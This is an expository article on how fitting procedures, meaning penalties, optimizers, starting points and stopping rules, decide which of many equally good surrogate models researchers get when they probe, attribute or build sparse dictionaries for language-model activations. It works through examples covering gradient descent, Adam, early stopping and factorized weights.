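# How fitting procedures shape probes, attribution regressions and sparse dictionaries

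## What surrogate models are and why many of them fit equally well

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally and why they produce the outputs they do. A large language model contains billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read an explanation directly from them. Researchers therefore often record the network's internal states or outputs on many inputs, fit a much simpler model to these records, and use the simpler model to draw conclusions about the network. The network is called the *target model*, and the simpler model is called the *surrogate model*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, describes interpretability methods in general this way, with each method having a set of questions about the network, a class of allowed surrogates and a measure of error.

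Fitting a surrogate requires data and a *fitting procedure*, which consists of a loss to minimize, perhaps a penalty, a way to express the surrogate in trainable parameters, a starting point, an optimizer, a stopping rule and a random seed. The data are often compatible with many surrogates, and the fitting procedure then determines which one the researcher obtains.

### Activations and directions

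A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the token's *activation* at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each activation a is a point in a space of d = 4,096 dimensions.

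A direction in that space is a vector v of length one. Multiplying v and a entry by entry and summing gives a single number, vᵀa, the activation's position along the direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, that vᵀa approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of v to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. They regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so the direction for a concept can point anywhere, and researchers usually have to find it with a fitting procedure.

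The *variance along a direction* is the average squared distance of vᵀa from its own mean over a dataset. Activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. The low-variance directions cause many of the problems described below.

### Probes, attribution regressions and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small supervised model that predicts a property of the input from activations. The linear version has one weight per dimension and an intercept:

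ŷ = wᵀa + b

If the property is a number, such as a person's year of birth, the usual loss is *least squares*, the sum over examples of (ŷ − y)². For a yes-or-no property, coded y = +1 or −1, the usual loss is the *logistic loss*, the sum of log(1 + exp(−yŷ)), which is small when ŷ has the correct sign and a large magnitude. The researcher can add a penalty to either loss, scaled by a constant λ that they choose. *Ridge* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them. *Lasso* adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

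Probes are used in practice as well as in research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers for Google's Gemini models, uses a linear probe as one baseline. This probe scores an input by averaging wᵀa over all its tokens.

An *attribution regression* has the target model's output on its left-hand side. Its inputs are indicators vⱼ, equal to 1 if a given piece was present and 0 if the researcher removed it:

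ŷ = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The pieces can be parts of an input, passages in a prompt or training examples. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a language model's answer to the sentences in its context. It draws random subsets of the sentences, deletes the rest, and computes each time the probability p that the model gives its original answer. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because p must lie between 0 and 1 while a linear formula can produce any value, and fits the weights by lasso. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score. In *Datamodels* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2022), the indicators mark training examples, so every row of the regression requires the output of a model trained on a different subset. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which builds on that work, interprets the coefficient wⱼ as the influence of training example j on one particular prediction.

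A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds every activation from a few of them:

z = ReLU(Ea + c),  â = Dz + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder E turns an activation a into a code z, and the decoder D turns the code back into an approximate activation â. Each entry of z is a *latent*, with a row of E that detects it and a column of D that it writes to â. The reconstruction loss, ‖a − â‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. This loss alone does not favour codes with few nonzero entries, so the original method adds an *L1 penalty*, λ times the sum of the entries of z. The *TopK* rule instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues report that values of k between 32 and 150 are common. They also explain that L1 training usually fixes the length of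 the decoder columns at one because the SAE could otherwise halve every code and double every column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled activations from Llama-2-7B and fits a linear probe by least squares. Each example supplies one equation, and the 4,096 weights and the intercept make 4,097 unknowns. Barring coincidences, the equations have a 2,097-dimensional space of exact solutions, all with zero training error. There are many solutions because the 2,000 activations have no variance along some directions. The researcher can add any multiple of such a direction to the weight vector and adjust the intercept without changing any prediction on the training data.

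This situation is common. One example in *ContextCite* uses only 32 ablations of a 98-sentence context, which leaves at least 67 dimensions of the weights and intercept undetermined before the lasso penalty is applied. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) concerns probes trained with very few examples of one class. When a linear probe can separate two classes perfectly, as it nearly always can with fewer examples than dimensions, the logistic loss has no minimum because scaling up the separating weights always lowers it. The fitted weights therefore depend on when the optimizer stops.

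More data removes the exact ties. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted birth-year probes on the same 4,096 dimensions to 8,000 prompts, about twice as many examples as unknowns, so their least-squares solution was unique. But a unique solution can still be poorly determined. Moving the weights away from the least-squares solution by an amount c along a direction v raises the mean squared error by exactly c² times the variance along v. If that variance is one hundred-millionth, moving the weights by 100 raises the error by only 0.0001.

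Near-duplicate coordinates produce such quiet directions. Suppose two units have almost identical activations on every input, and a property equals twice that shared value. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (101, −99) all predict the property well, but they support different interpretations of the network: the first unit carries the property, the second does, both do equally, or the property depends on a small difference between the two. Ridge selects (1, 1), whose squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for either single unit and 20,002 for (101, −99). Lasso also rules out (101, −99), but it penalizes the other three equally because the absolute values of each pair sum to 2. Tiny differences in the data or details of the solver then determine which weights it returns.

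SAEs have a further source of freedom, because the dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions. Suppose a dictionary for a flat plane has three directions, east, north and north-east. The point one step east and one step north can be rebuilt perfectly as one unit of east plus one of north, or as about 1.41 units of north-east alone. An L1 penalty selects the second, because its coefficients sum to 1.41 rather than 2, while TopK with k = 2 permits both. A realistic dictionary, eight times as wide as Llama-2-7B's residual stream, has 32,768 latents for 4,096 dimensions. For any given activation, exact reconstruction alone would leave the code free to vary in 28,672 dimensions. Sparsity removes most of that freedom, but not necessarily all of it, because training also has to find the dictionary. Classical theory guarantees recovery of a true dictionary, if there is one, when its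 directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think that condition probably fails in large language models.

### What settles the choice

In all of these cases, the software returns one solution, so something must select it. *Explicit regularization* does this through a penalty or constraint written into the fitting problem, such as ridge, lasso, the L1 term or the TopK rule. Readers can find it in the methods section and question it. *Implicit regularization* is a bias toward some well-fitting solutions that comes from the optimization and is not written into the loss. For example, gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at one particular member of the 2,097-dimensional family above. When a paper reports "a linear probe with no regularization", the starting point and stopping time still regularize the probe, and the paper may not mention them.

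Statisticians would call the weights in these examples *non-identifiable* because different values fit the data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the term to explanations. An interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one admissible surrogate has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore, such as the order in which an SAE numbers its latents. The paper separates this problem from estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. Better error bars do not resolve non-identifiability, so when two explanations tie for the lowest error, it is honest to report both.

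### Equal predictions, different explanations

The problem is older than neural network interpretability. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman considered choosing the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. To illustrate, he wrote out three possible equations. The second shares no variable with the other two, and the first and third share only one. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this existence of many different models with about equal error the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses to the same event give incompatible accounts.

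In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) confirms the effect for a wide variety of datasets. Her group can now list every good model in some classes, including sparse decision trees. She sees the effect as useful because, where many models do well, some of them are probably simple. She attributes it to noise in the outcomes and expects less multiplicity where the input determines the answer. That caveat partly applies here, since a target model normally gives the same activations when run twice on the same input under the same settings. But the counting argument still holds, because 32 equations cannot determine 99 unknowns, however exact the measurements are.

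For some purposes, it doesn't matter which of the tied weight vectors is used. If a company wants a probe to flag harmful requests and has tested it on the kind of traffic it will be used on, any of them will do. But they are tied only on inputs like those in the data. New inputs may vary along directions in which the fitting data did not vary, and the tied probes can then disagree by any amount.

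Explanation is more demanding because the researcher interprets the weights themselves. "This direction is where the network stores the year of birth" is a claim about w, and low error on ŷ does not establish it. A successful probe also does not show that the network depends on the property, since an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Among the birth-year probes that Emneby and colleagues compared, the least-squares probe had the lowest prediction error, yet changing activations along its direction barely affected the model's output. Changing them along the direction of a ridge probe with a larger error did affect it.

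A perfect fit, even under intervention, does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many subnetworks reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and any given subnetwork had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms both got a perfect score on a test based on interventions. These results come from toy networks, and the explanations are logic circuits, which are more flexible than a linear probe.

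### When a conclusion depends on the fit

It would be too strict to distrust every conclusion that some other fitting procedure could overturn. A probe that stops after one step of training will disagree with a good one, and nobody should care. The criterion used from here on is narrower: *a conclusion depends on the fit if it changes between procedures that the data and the research question give no reason to choose between.*

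Psychologists have worked on the same problem in their data analyses. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2019), in *Specification Curve*, recommend running every analysis that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant with the others, then examining how the results vary. Of the three published findings they tested this way, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers too readily call choices arbitrary when they are not. Del Giudice and Gangestad separate decisions whose options are equivalent in principle from those whose options are not and those where equivalence is uncertain, and would treat comparisons across the uncertain group as exploratory.

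This sorting also works well for surrogate models. Two random seeds are clearly equivalent, yet a claim about an SAE latent can hold under one and fail under the other, in which case the claim depends on the fit. Two values of a ridge penalty stop being equivalent once one does better on a held-out test or on an intervention that matches the research question. It is often unclear whether L1 or TopK better suits a given set of activations, and then a claim that holds under only one of them is in doubt but not yet refuted.

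Some dependence on the fitting procedure is deliberate and defensible. *ContextCite* has to assume that only a few sentences matter, because 32 ablations could not otherwise determine 98 weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses lasso so that it can fit with fewer ablations than there are sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two. The number was often small, even in long contexts. They also found that lasso needed far fewer ablations than plain least squares to predict unseen ones accurately. These results are a reason to prefer the sparse fit, and getting different scores from least squares on the same 32 ablations does not refute it.

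The assumption limits what the fit can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting such restrictions as assumptions so that readers don't mistake them for findings. Lasso returns many zero weights partly because its penalty favors them, so a short list of non-zero weights is weak evidence that the answer depended on few sentences. The count of removals is much better evidence because it doesn't involve a fit.

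## Working out what gradient descent selects in a linear fit

Lasso's loss includes a term that favors zero weights, but no term in the loss shows which solutions an optimizer favors. For linear surrogates, a short calculation can often identify these solutions, which depend on the optimizer, the starting point and the number of steps.

Suppose a linear model with two weights and no intercept is fit to one observation, with input x = (2, 1) and target y = 5. The model predicts ŷ = 2w₁ + w₂, so every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 has zero error, for example (2, 1), (5/3, 5/3), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5).

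### Two optimizers on one observation

*Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. For the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient is (ŷ − y)x. With input x = (2, 1), target y = 5 and zero weights, the error is −5 and the gradient is (−10, −5), so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.5). The next two steps move them to (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (2, 1).

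*Sign descent* keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Both entries are negative at the start, so both weights rise by the same amount. With steps of 0.1, the prediction rises by 0.3 each step, reaches 4.8 after 16 steps and then alternates between 5.1 and 4.8. For sign descent to converge, the steps have to shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum is unlimited. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that with such steps and a single observation, sign descent from zero converges to y · sign(x)/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. Here that is 5 · (1, 1)/3 = (5/3, 5/3).

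Sign descent matters mainly as a simplified version of Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size, so all weights move at similar speeds. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) showed that Adam and two relatives, AdaGrad and RMSProp, also reach (5/3, 5/3) in a case like this one. The paper's lemma requires the weights to start at zero. It also requires an exact solution whose weights all have the same magnitude and signs that match those of Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the observations. Such a solution always exists for a single observation but rarely for larger datasets.

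A researcher who reads the weights as importance would conclude from (2, 1) that the first input matters twice as much as the second, and from (5/3, 5/3) that they matter equally. Lasso with a very small penalty would give (2.5, 0), which would suggest that the second input doesn't matter. The single observation is consistent with all three solutions, and each is the smallest by a different measure: (2, 1) has the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest maximum weight, and (2.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute weights.

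The choice of optimizer can also affect predictions on new examples. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the first input equals the label, the next two are always 1, and every other nonzero input occurs in only one training example. The adaptive methods give all these inputs weights of equal magnitude. The two constant inputs therefore outweigh the informative one on new examples, and the classifier assigns them all to the positive class. Gradient descent on the same data makes no errors. The construction is deliberately extreme, but real datasets often have a similar mix of a few common inputs and many rare ones.

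### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

The result for gradient descent holds for any number of observations. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the activations and y₁, …, yₙ their targets, and suppose that some weight vector fits all the targets exactly. At weights w, the gradient of the squared error is, up to a constant factor, the sum of (wᵀaᵢ − yᵢ)aᵢ, so every update is a weighted sum of the activations. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the *span* of the data, which is the set of all such weighted sums.

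Now let w* be the zero-error solution that gradient descent reaches and let w′ be any other. They make the same predictions on the data, so their difference v = w′ − w* satisfies vᵀaᵢ = 0 for every i. Since v is perpendicular to every activation, it is also perpendicular to w*, which is a weighted sum of activations. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖²

so w′ is longer than w*. Gradient descent has found the one zero-error solution with the smallest L2 norm, the *minimum-norm solution*. In the example, (5/3, 5/3) differs from (2, 1) by (−1/3, 2/3), which is perpendicular to x, and its squared length is 5 + 5/9.

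The proof works for any learning rate small enough for convergence, provided an exact solution exists. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to gradients from random subsets of the data and, when the weights start at zero, to momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The same argument fails for sign descent, because the sign of a weighted sum of activations need not lie in their span. Gunasekar and colleagues also looked for a general rule for steepest descent under other norms, which includes sign descent, but found none for squared loss. In their example with two observations and three weights, the endpoint changed with the learning rate, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the smallest solution in the corresponding norm.

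If gradient descent starts somewhere other than zero, it ends at the exact solution closest to the start. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that this is because it never moves perpendicular to the data. From (0, 3), the example ends at (0.8, 3.4), where the second weight is more than four times the first. Many probe implementations start from small random weights. In the earlier case of 2,000 activations from Llama-2-7B, the random starting values in roughly 2,100 dimensions remain in the finished probe.

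The units of the inputs also affect the solution. Suppose a researcher halves the first input before fitting, so that x becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent then gives (2.5, 2.5), which is (1.25, 2.5) in the original units, and the second input now seems twice as important as the first. Standardizing every coordinate to unit variance rescales the inputs in this way. Changing the parameterization by writing each weight as the square of a trainable number also changes the solution that gradient descent reaches, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, although the loss as a function of the weights stays the same.

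Rotating the coordinates leaves the L2 norm unchanged, so gradient descent from zero still finds the same direction, but sign descent can find a different one. If the researcher rotates the plane until x lies along the first axis, only one weight moves, and sign descent ends at (2, 1) in the original coordinates instead of (5/3, 5/3). This is a reason to be more suspicious of sign-like optimizers in a probe than in an attribution regression. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, whereas those of an attribution regression are sentences or training examples, which have a meaning of their own.

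### Stopping early works like a penalty

With one observation, stopping early shrinks both weights by the same factor. Real activations vary along thousands of directions, which gradient descent fits at very different speeds, so the stopping time also changes the probe's direction.

The speeds follow from a simple equation. Take a principal direction of the activations, meaning one of a set of perpendicular directions along which they are uncorrelated, and let s be the variance along it. Let c be the probe's weight along that direction and c* the weight that least squares would give. *Gradient flow* is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On half the mean squared error it changes c at the rate s(c* − c), so a start at zero gives

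c(t) = c* · (1 − exp(−st))

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Ridge with penalty λ minimizes s(c − c*)² + λc² along the same direction, and the solution is c* · s/(s + λ). Both methods therefore fit a share of the least-squares weight that grows with the variance. Setting λ = 1/t makes the shares comparable:

| Variance s | Time t | Gradient flow | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
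| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% (to many decimals) | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 90.9% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching t = 10 takes 1,000 steps and reaching t = 1,000 takes 100,000. A probe stopped at t = 10 has fitted nearly all of the least-squares weight along the high-variance direction, but less than a tenth of it along the direction with variance 0.01. Along a direction with a variance of one hundred-millionth, it would have fitted only 0.001% even at t = 1,000. Gradient descent without a penalty can therefore stop far from the least-squares solution, even when that solution is unique. In the birth-year experiments of Emneby and colleagues, a probe trained this way would probably have been closer to the ridge probe than to the least-squares one.

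Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that gradient flow at time t exactly solves a least-squares problem with a squared penalty whose size in each direction is s/(exp(st) − 1), where s is the variance of the data in that direction. At t = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.00000045 for a direction with variance 0.01 and about 0.00095 for one with variance 0.0001, roughly 2,000 times as large, so no single ridge penalty can match both.

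Their main result compares gradient flow and ridge by *risk*, the expected squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. It holds for any inputs, provided the targets are a linear function of them plus noise that is uncorrelated across examples and has constant variance. The risk of gradient flow at any time t is then at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with penalty 1/t. The proof shows that, in each direction, the share gradient flow has not yet fitted is never larger than the same share for ridge, and the share it has fitted is at most 1.2985 times as large. Error from noise grows with the square of the fitted share, and 1.2985² is about 1.69. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 inputs, the largest ratio between the risks was 1.22, and when t and the ridge penalty were each set to their best values, the risks differed by less than half a percent.

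This is a strong reason to treat early stopping and ridge as interchangeable for someone who only wants good estimates on average. But the coefficients can still differ, because two estimates can be equally far from the truth without being the same. In the calculation above, the fitted shares differ most when st is about 2.5, by 20 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that true linear coefficients exist, which may not be the case for a property stored in a neural network. A researcher who interprets the weights should therefore report the learning rate and the number of steps, just as they would report a ridge penalty.

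### Separable classes and the maximum margin

When a linear probe can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit. The probe's classifications depend only on the direction of the weights. The *margin* of a direction is the distance from the separating plane to the closest training example, or the smallest value of yᵢwᵀaᵢ/‖w‖. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the same direction, although the logistic loss has no explicit margin or norm term.

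This happens because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Each correctly classified example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−yᵢwᵀaᵢ). If the closest example has a score yᵢwᵀaᵢ of 5 and another has a score of 6, the closest contributes about 2.7 times as strongly. When the weights have grown tenfold in the same direction, the scores are 50 and 60, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples nearest to the plane matter, and the weight vector approaches a weighted sum of them, which is the form of the maximum-margin solution.

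The same exponential makes the process slow, since the updates become tiny as the scores grow. Soudry and colleagues showed that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t is now the number of steps, ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore reduces the loss about a thousandfold and only halves the error in the direction.

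The observation x = (2, 1) shows how extreme this can be. With the label +1, its maximum-margin direction is (2, 1). Gradient descent starting from (0, 3) with a learning rate of 1 reaches weights of about (2.2, 4.1) after 1,000 steps and about (5.0, 5.5) after a million, when the loss is 0.0000002. The second weight is still larger, although in the limit the first will be twice the second. Unlike in least squares, the effect of the starting point eventually disappears, but only after more steps than anyone would ever run.

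The theorem holds for any starting point, any sufficiently small fixed learning rate and any separable dataset. It covers an intercept only as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The squared intercept then counts toward the norm, so the result is not quite the standard support vector machine.

Training for most probes stops long before the limit, at a point that depends on the stopping rule. At zero weights, all examples contribute equally to the gradient, so if the classes are equally large, the first step goes along the difference between their means. Later steps depend more and more on the few examples near the boundary, which may be unusual or mislabelled. Validation loss is not enough to decide when to stop, because the loss on each remaining mistake rises as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data.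 Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead. For a probe, stopping based on loss and stopping based on error rate can select different directions from the same training run.

### Adam changes which margin counts

Researchers often train probes with Adam, and they usually train SAEs with it too. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε). The *stability constant* ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch.

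When the gradients are much larger than ε and change slowly, the ratio is close to plus or minus 1, and Adam behaves like sign descent. The relevant margin is then the *max-norm margin*, which divides by the largest absolute weight instead of the L2 norm. For x = (2, 1) with label +1, the weights (1, 1) have a max-norm margin of 3, while (2, 1) has one of 5/2. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam approaches the largest possible max-norm margin. If the learning rate shrinks as a power of t, but more slowly than 1/t, the gap to that maximum closes in polynomial time, much faster than the logarithmic rate of gradient descent. The theorem applies to *full-batch* training, where each step uses the gradient over the whole dataset, with ε set to zero. It also requires every weight to have a nonzero gradient at the start and puts a mild condition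 on the two running averages.

Most people train with Adam on mini-batches rather than the full batch. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the opposite extreme from full-batch training, in which Adam processes one example per step in a fixed cycle. The two methods differ in what they divide the gradient by. Suppose a weight receives a gradient of 1 from one example and −0.9 from another. Full-batch Adam sums them to 0.1, divides by the size of that sum and takes a full step. Single-example Adam averages the squares, 1 and 0.81, and divides each gradient by the root of that average, about 0.95. The two steps nearly cancel, leaving a net movement of about a tenth of a full step. A weight whose gradients nearly cancel across examples therefore moves much less than it would in full-batch training.

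The batch size, which many papers mention only in an appendix, can determine which direction a probe trained with Adam finds. Baek and colleagues proved that single-example Adam converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction on data where all coordinates of an example have the same absolute value, provided that the loss goes to zero and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate. Full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm direction on the same data. For other datasets, they derived a margin whose norm depends on the data, but only for a simplified version of the algorithm and assuming that its direction converges. In an experiment with ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam ended closer to the L2 direction than to the max-norm one. They also proved that sign descent with momentum keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size if the momentum is high enough.

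All of these results for Adam leave out the stability constant ε. When ε is positive, the gradients on separable data eventually become much smaller than ε, so the denominator becomes nearly constant and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Earlier theorems therefore gave Adam the same L2 bias as gradient descent, which seemed to contradict Zhang and colleagues. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) resolved the conflict by working out how long each phase lasts in full-batch training.

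Their analysis has two separate transitions. First, the updates stop resembling sign descent when the training loss falls to about the size of ε. The weights get measurably closer to the L2 direction only much later, because they have already grown large in the max-norm direction and the shrinking gradients take a very long time to turn them. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the number of steps is proportional to the square of log(1/ε) for the first transition and to some power of 1/ε for the second, where 1/ε is 100 million at the default setting. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the second transition takes exponentially long. Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. At their smallest ε, 10⁻¹¹, the updates had become almost indistinguishable from gradient descent while 83% of the gap in L2 margin remained. Soudry and colleagues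 had seen something similar on a small two-dimensional dataset, where Adam had not reached the L2 direction after two million epochs.

The max-norm result is therefore the one that matters in practice for full-batch Adam, even though the L2 result describes the limit. Fan and Szepesvári's theorem requires a decreasing learning rate and a sufficiently small ε. It doesn't cover random batches or the constant learning rates that many probe implementations use.

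### Probes trained for a few epochs

A probe trained on 2,000 activations in batches of 100 takes 100 steps over five epochs. None of the limits above describes such a probe well, but the calculations behind them still apply.

If a researcher trains a probe to predict a number by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, then t (the learning rate times the number of steps) is 1 after 100 steps. By then the probe has reached 63% of the least-squares weight along a direction with variance 1, but only 1% along a direction with variance 0.01. A property that the network stores in a low-variance direction would be almost absent from the probe's weights because training was short. The minimum-norm theorem would not apply, since it describes the end of training.

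For a probe that separates two classes, a short run of gradient descent from zero gives a direction between the difference of the class means and the maximum-margin direction, usually much closer to the difference of means. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves each weight by at most about 0.1 in 100 steps. Its first step is nearly the same size for every weight, however little the classes differ in that coordinate. Later batches reduce this effect for weights whose gradient keeps changing sign. Adam's stability constant has little effect as long as the training loss is far above 10⁻⁸. The starting point matters because 100 small steps cannot outweigh random initial weights of similar size.

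An explicit ridge penalty removes most of this dependence. With a positive λ on the weights, the squared loss and the logistic loss (when both classes are present) each have exactly one minimum, even on separable data, so every optimizer that reaches it returns the same probe from any starting point. As λ approaches zero, the direction of the logistic solution approaches the L2 maximum-margin direction, but larger values of λ generally give a different direction. The researcher still has to choose λ and train until the weights stop changing. If training stops after five epochs, a penalized probe depends on the optimizer in much the same way as an unpenalized one.

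## Working out what factorized weights and gradient noise change

The calculations so far assume that the optimizer trains the weights directly. A researcher can also write each weight, or a whole weight matrix, as a product of trainable factors. The surrogate is still a linear function of its inputs, but gradient descent selects a different solution among those that fit the data. Randomness in the gradients can also change which solution it selects.

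### Weights written as squares

Take the observation x = (2, 1) with target y = 5 again, and write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ². The optimizer now trains u₁ and u₂. The gradient of ½(ŷ − y)² with respect to uᵢ is 2(ŷ − y)xᵢuᵢ, so under gradient flow

dwᵢ/dt = 4(y − ŷ)xᵢwᵢ

The growth of each weight is proportional to its current size. Since x₁ is twice x₂, the logarithm of w₁ rises exactly twice as much as the logarithm of w₂. If both weights start at a, then w₁/a = (w₂/a)². Substituting this into the zero-error condition 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 leaves one equation:

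(2/a)w₂² + w₂ = 5

With a = 0.0001, the positive solution is w₂ ≈ 0.016, and the weights end near (2.49, 0.016). The second weight has grown 158-fold, and the first by the square of that factor. With a = 1, the weights end near (1.82, 1.35).

Gradient descent on the plain weights would end at (2.00, 1.00) from a = 0.0001 and at (1.80, 1.40) from a = 1. Squaring therefore makes almost no difference at a = 1, but at a = 0.0001 it raises the ratio of the two weights from 2:1 to 158:1.

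Squares cannot be negative, so theorists usually study wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², with both squares starting at a. The weights then start at zero whatever a is. The first square grows by some factor e^(cxᵢ) while the second shrinks by the same factor, which gives

wᵢ = a(e^(cxᵢ) − e^(−cxᵢ))

where c is the same for both weights and rises during training until the error is zero. For a large a, a tiny c is enough. The bracket is then almost exactly 2cxᵢ, so the weights are proportional to x, as in the minimum-norm solution. For a small a, c has to be large and the exponential growth dominates.

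| Start a | Weights as u² | Weights as u² − v² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (2.49, 0.02) | (2.49, 0.02) |
| 1 | (1.82, 1.35) | (2.04, 0.92) |
| 100 | (0.21, 4.58) | (2.00, 1.00) |

The right-hand column runs from nearly the lasso solution, (2.5, 0), to the minimum-norm solution, even though the loss has no penalty. The left-hand column differs at a = 100 because its weights start far too large and must shrink, and the first shrinks faster.

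### How small the start has to be

Theorists call a model with elementwise factors a *diagonal linear network*. For two factors and nonnegative weights, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, give the function that gradient flow minimizes among all exact solutions. With equal starts it is the sum of wᵢ(log(wᵢ/a) − 1), which separates into two parts:

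log(1/a) · Σwᵢ + Σwᵢ(log wᵢ − 1)

At a = 0.0001, log(1/a) is about 9.2, so the sum of the weights, which is what lasso penalizes, dominates. But the logarithm grows slowly, so making the starting value a ten thousand times smaller only doubles the sum's coefficient and roughly doubles the time the weights need to grow.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut use a bound on how far the final sum of weights can exceed the smallest possible sum, Q. With two factors and d weights that all start at a, the excess is at most a fraction log(d)/log(Q/(da)) of Q. For a probe with d = 4,096 dimensions, Q = 1 and a = 10⁻⁸, the bound is 82%, which guarantees very little. With three factors and the same starting weights, the bound is about 5%. The true excess can be much smaller than the bound. In the example with a = 0.0001, the sum is 2.508 against a minimum of 2.5, so the excess is 0.3%, while the bound is 7%.

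Extra factors favor sparse solutions because a weight's growth rate then depends more steeply on its size. With wᵢ = uᵢ³, the growth rate is proportional to wᵢ^(4/3) rather than wᵢ, the rate for two factors, and the same start of 0.0001 ends near (2.4996, 0.0007). *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that, for squared loss, diagonal networks of any depth from two up move from the L1 solution to the L2 solution as the starting weights get larger.

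The relative sizes of the starting values also matter, and *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) separates this effect from that of their overall scale. In the earlier example of two duplicate units, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the property. Plain gradient descent preserves the difference between the starting weights, so starts of 0.001 and 0.0001 end at almost exactly (1, 1). With squared weights, it preserves their ratio instead, so the same starts end at (1.82, 0.18), and a researcher would conclude that the first unit carries most of the property. Shrinking both starting values by the same factor doesn't help, because the ratio stays at ten to one.

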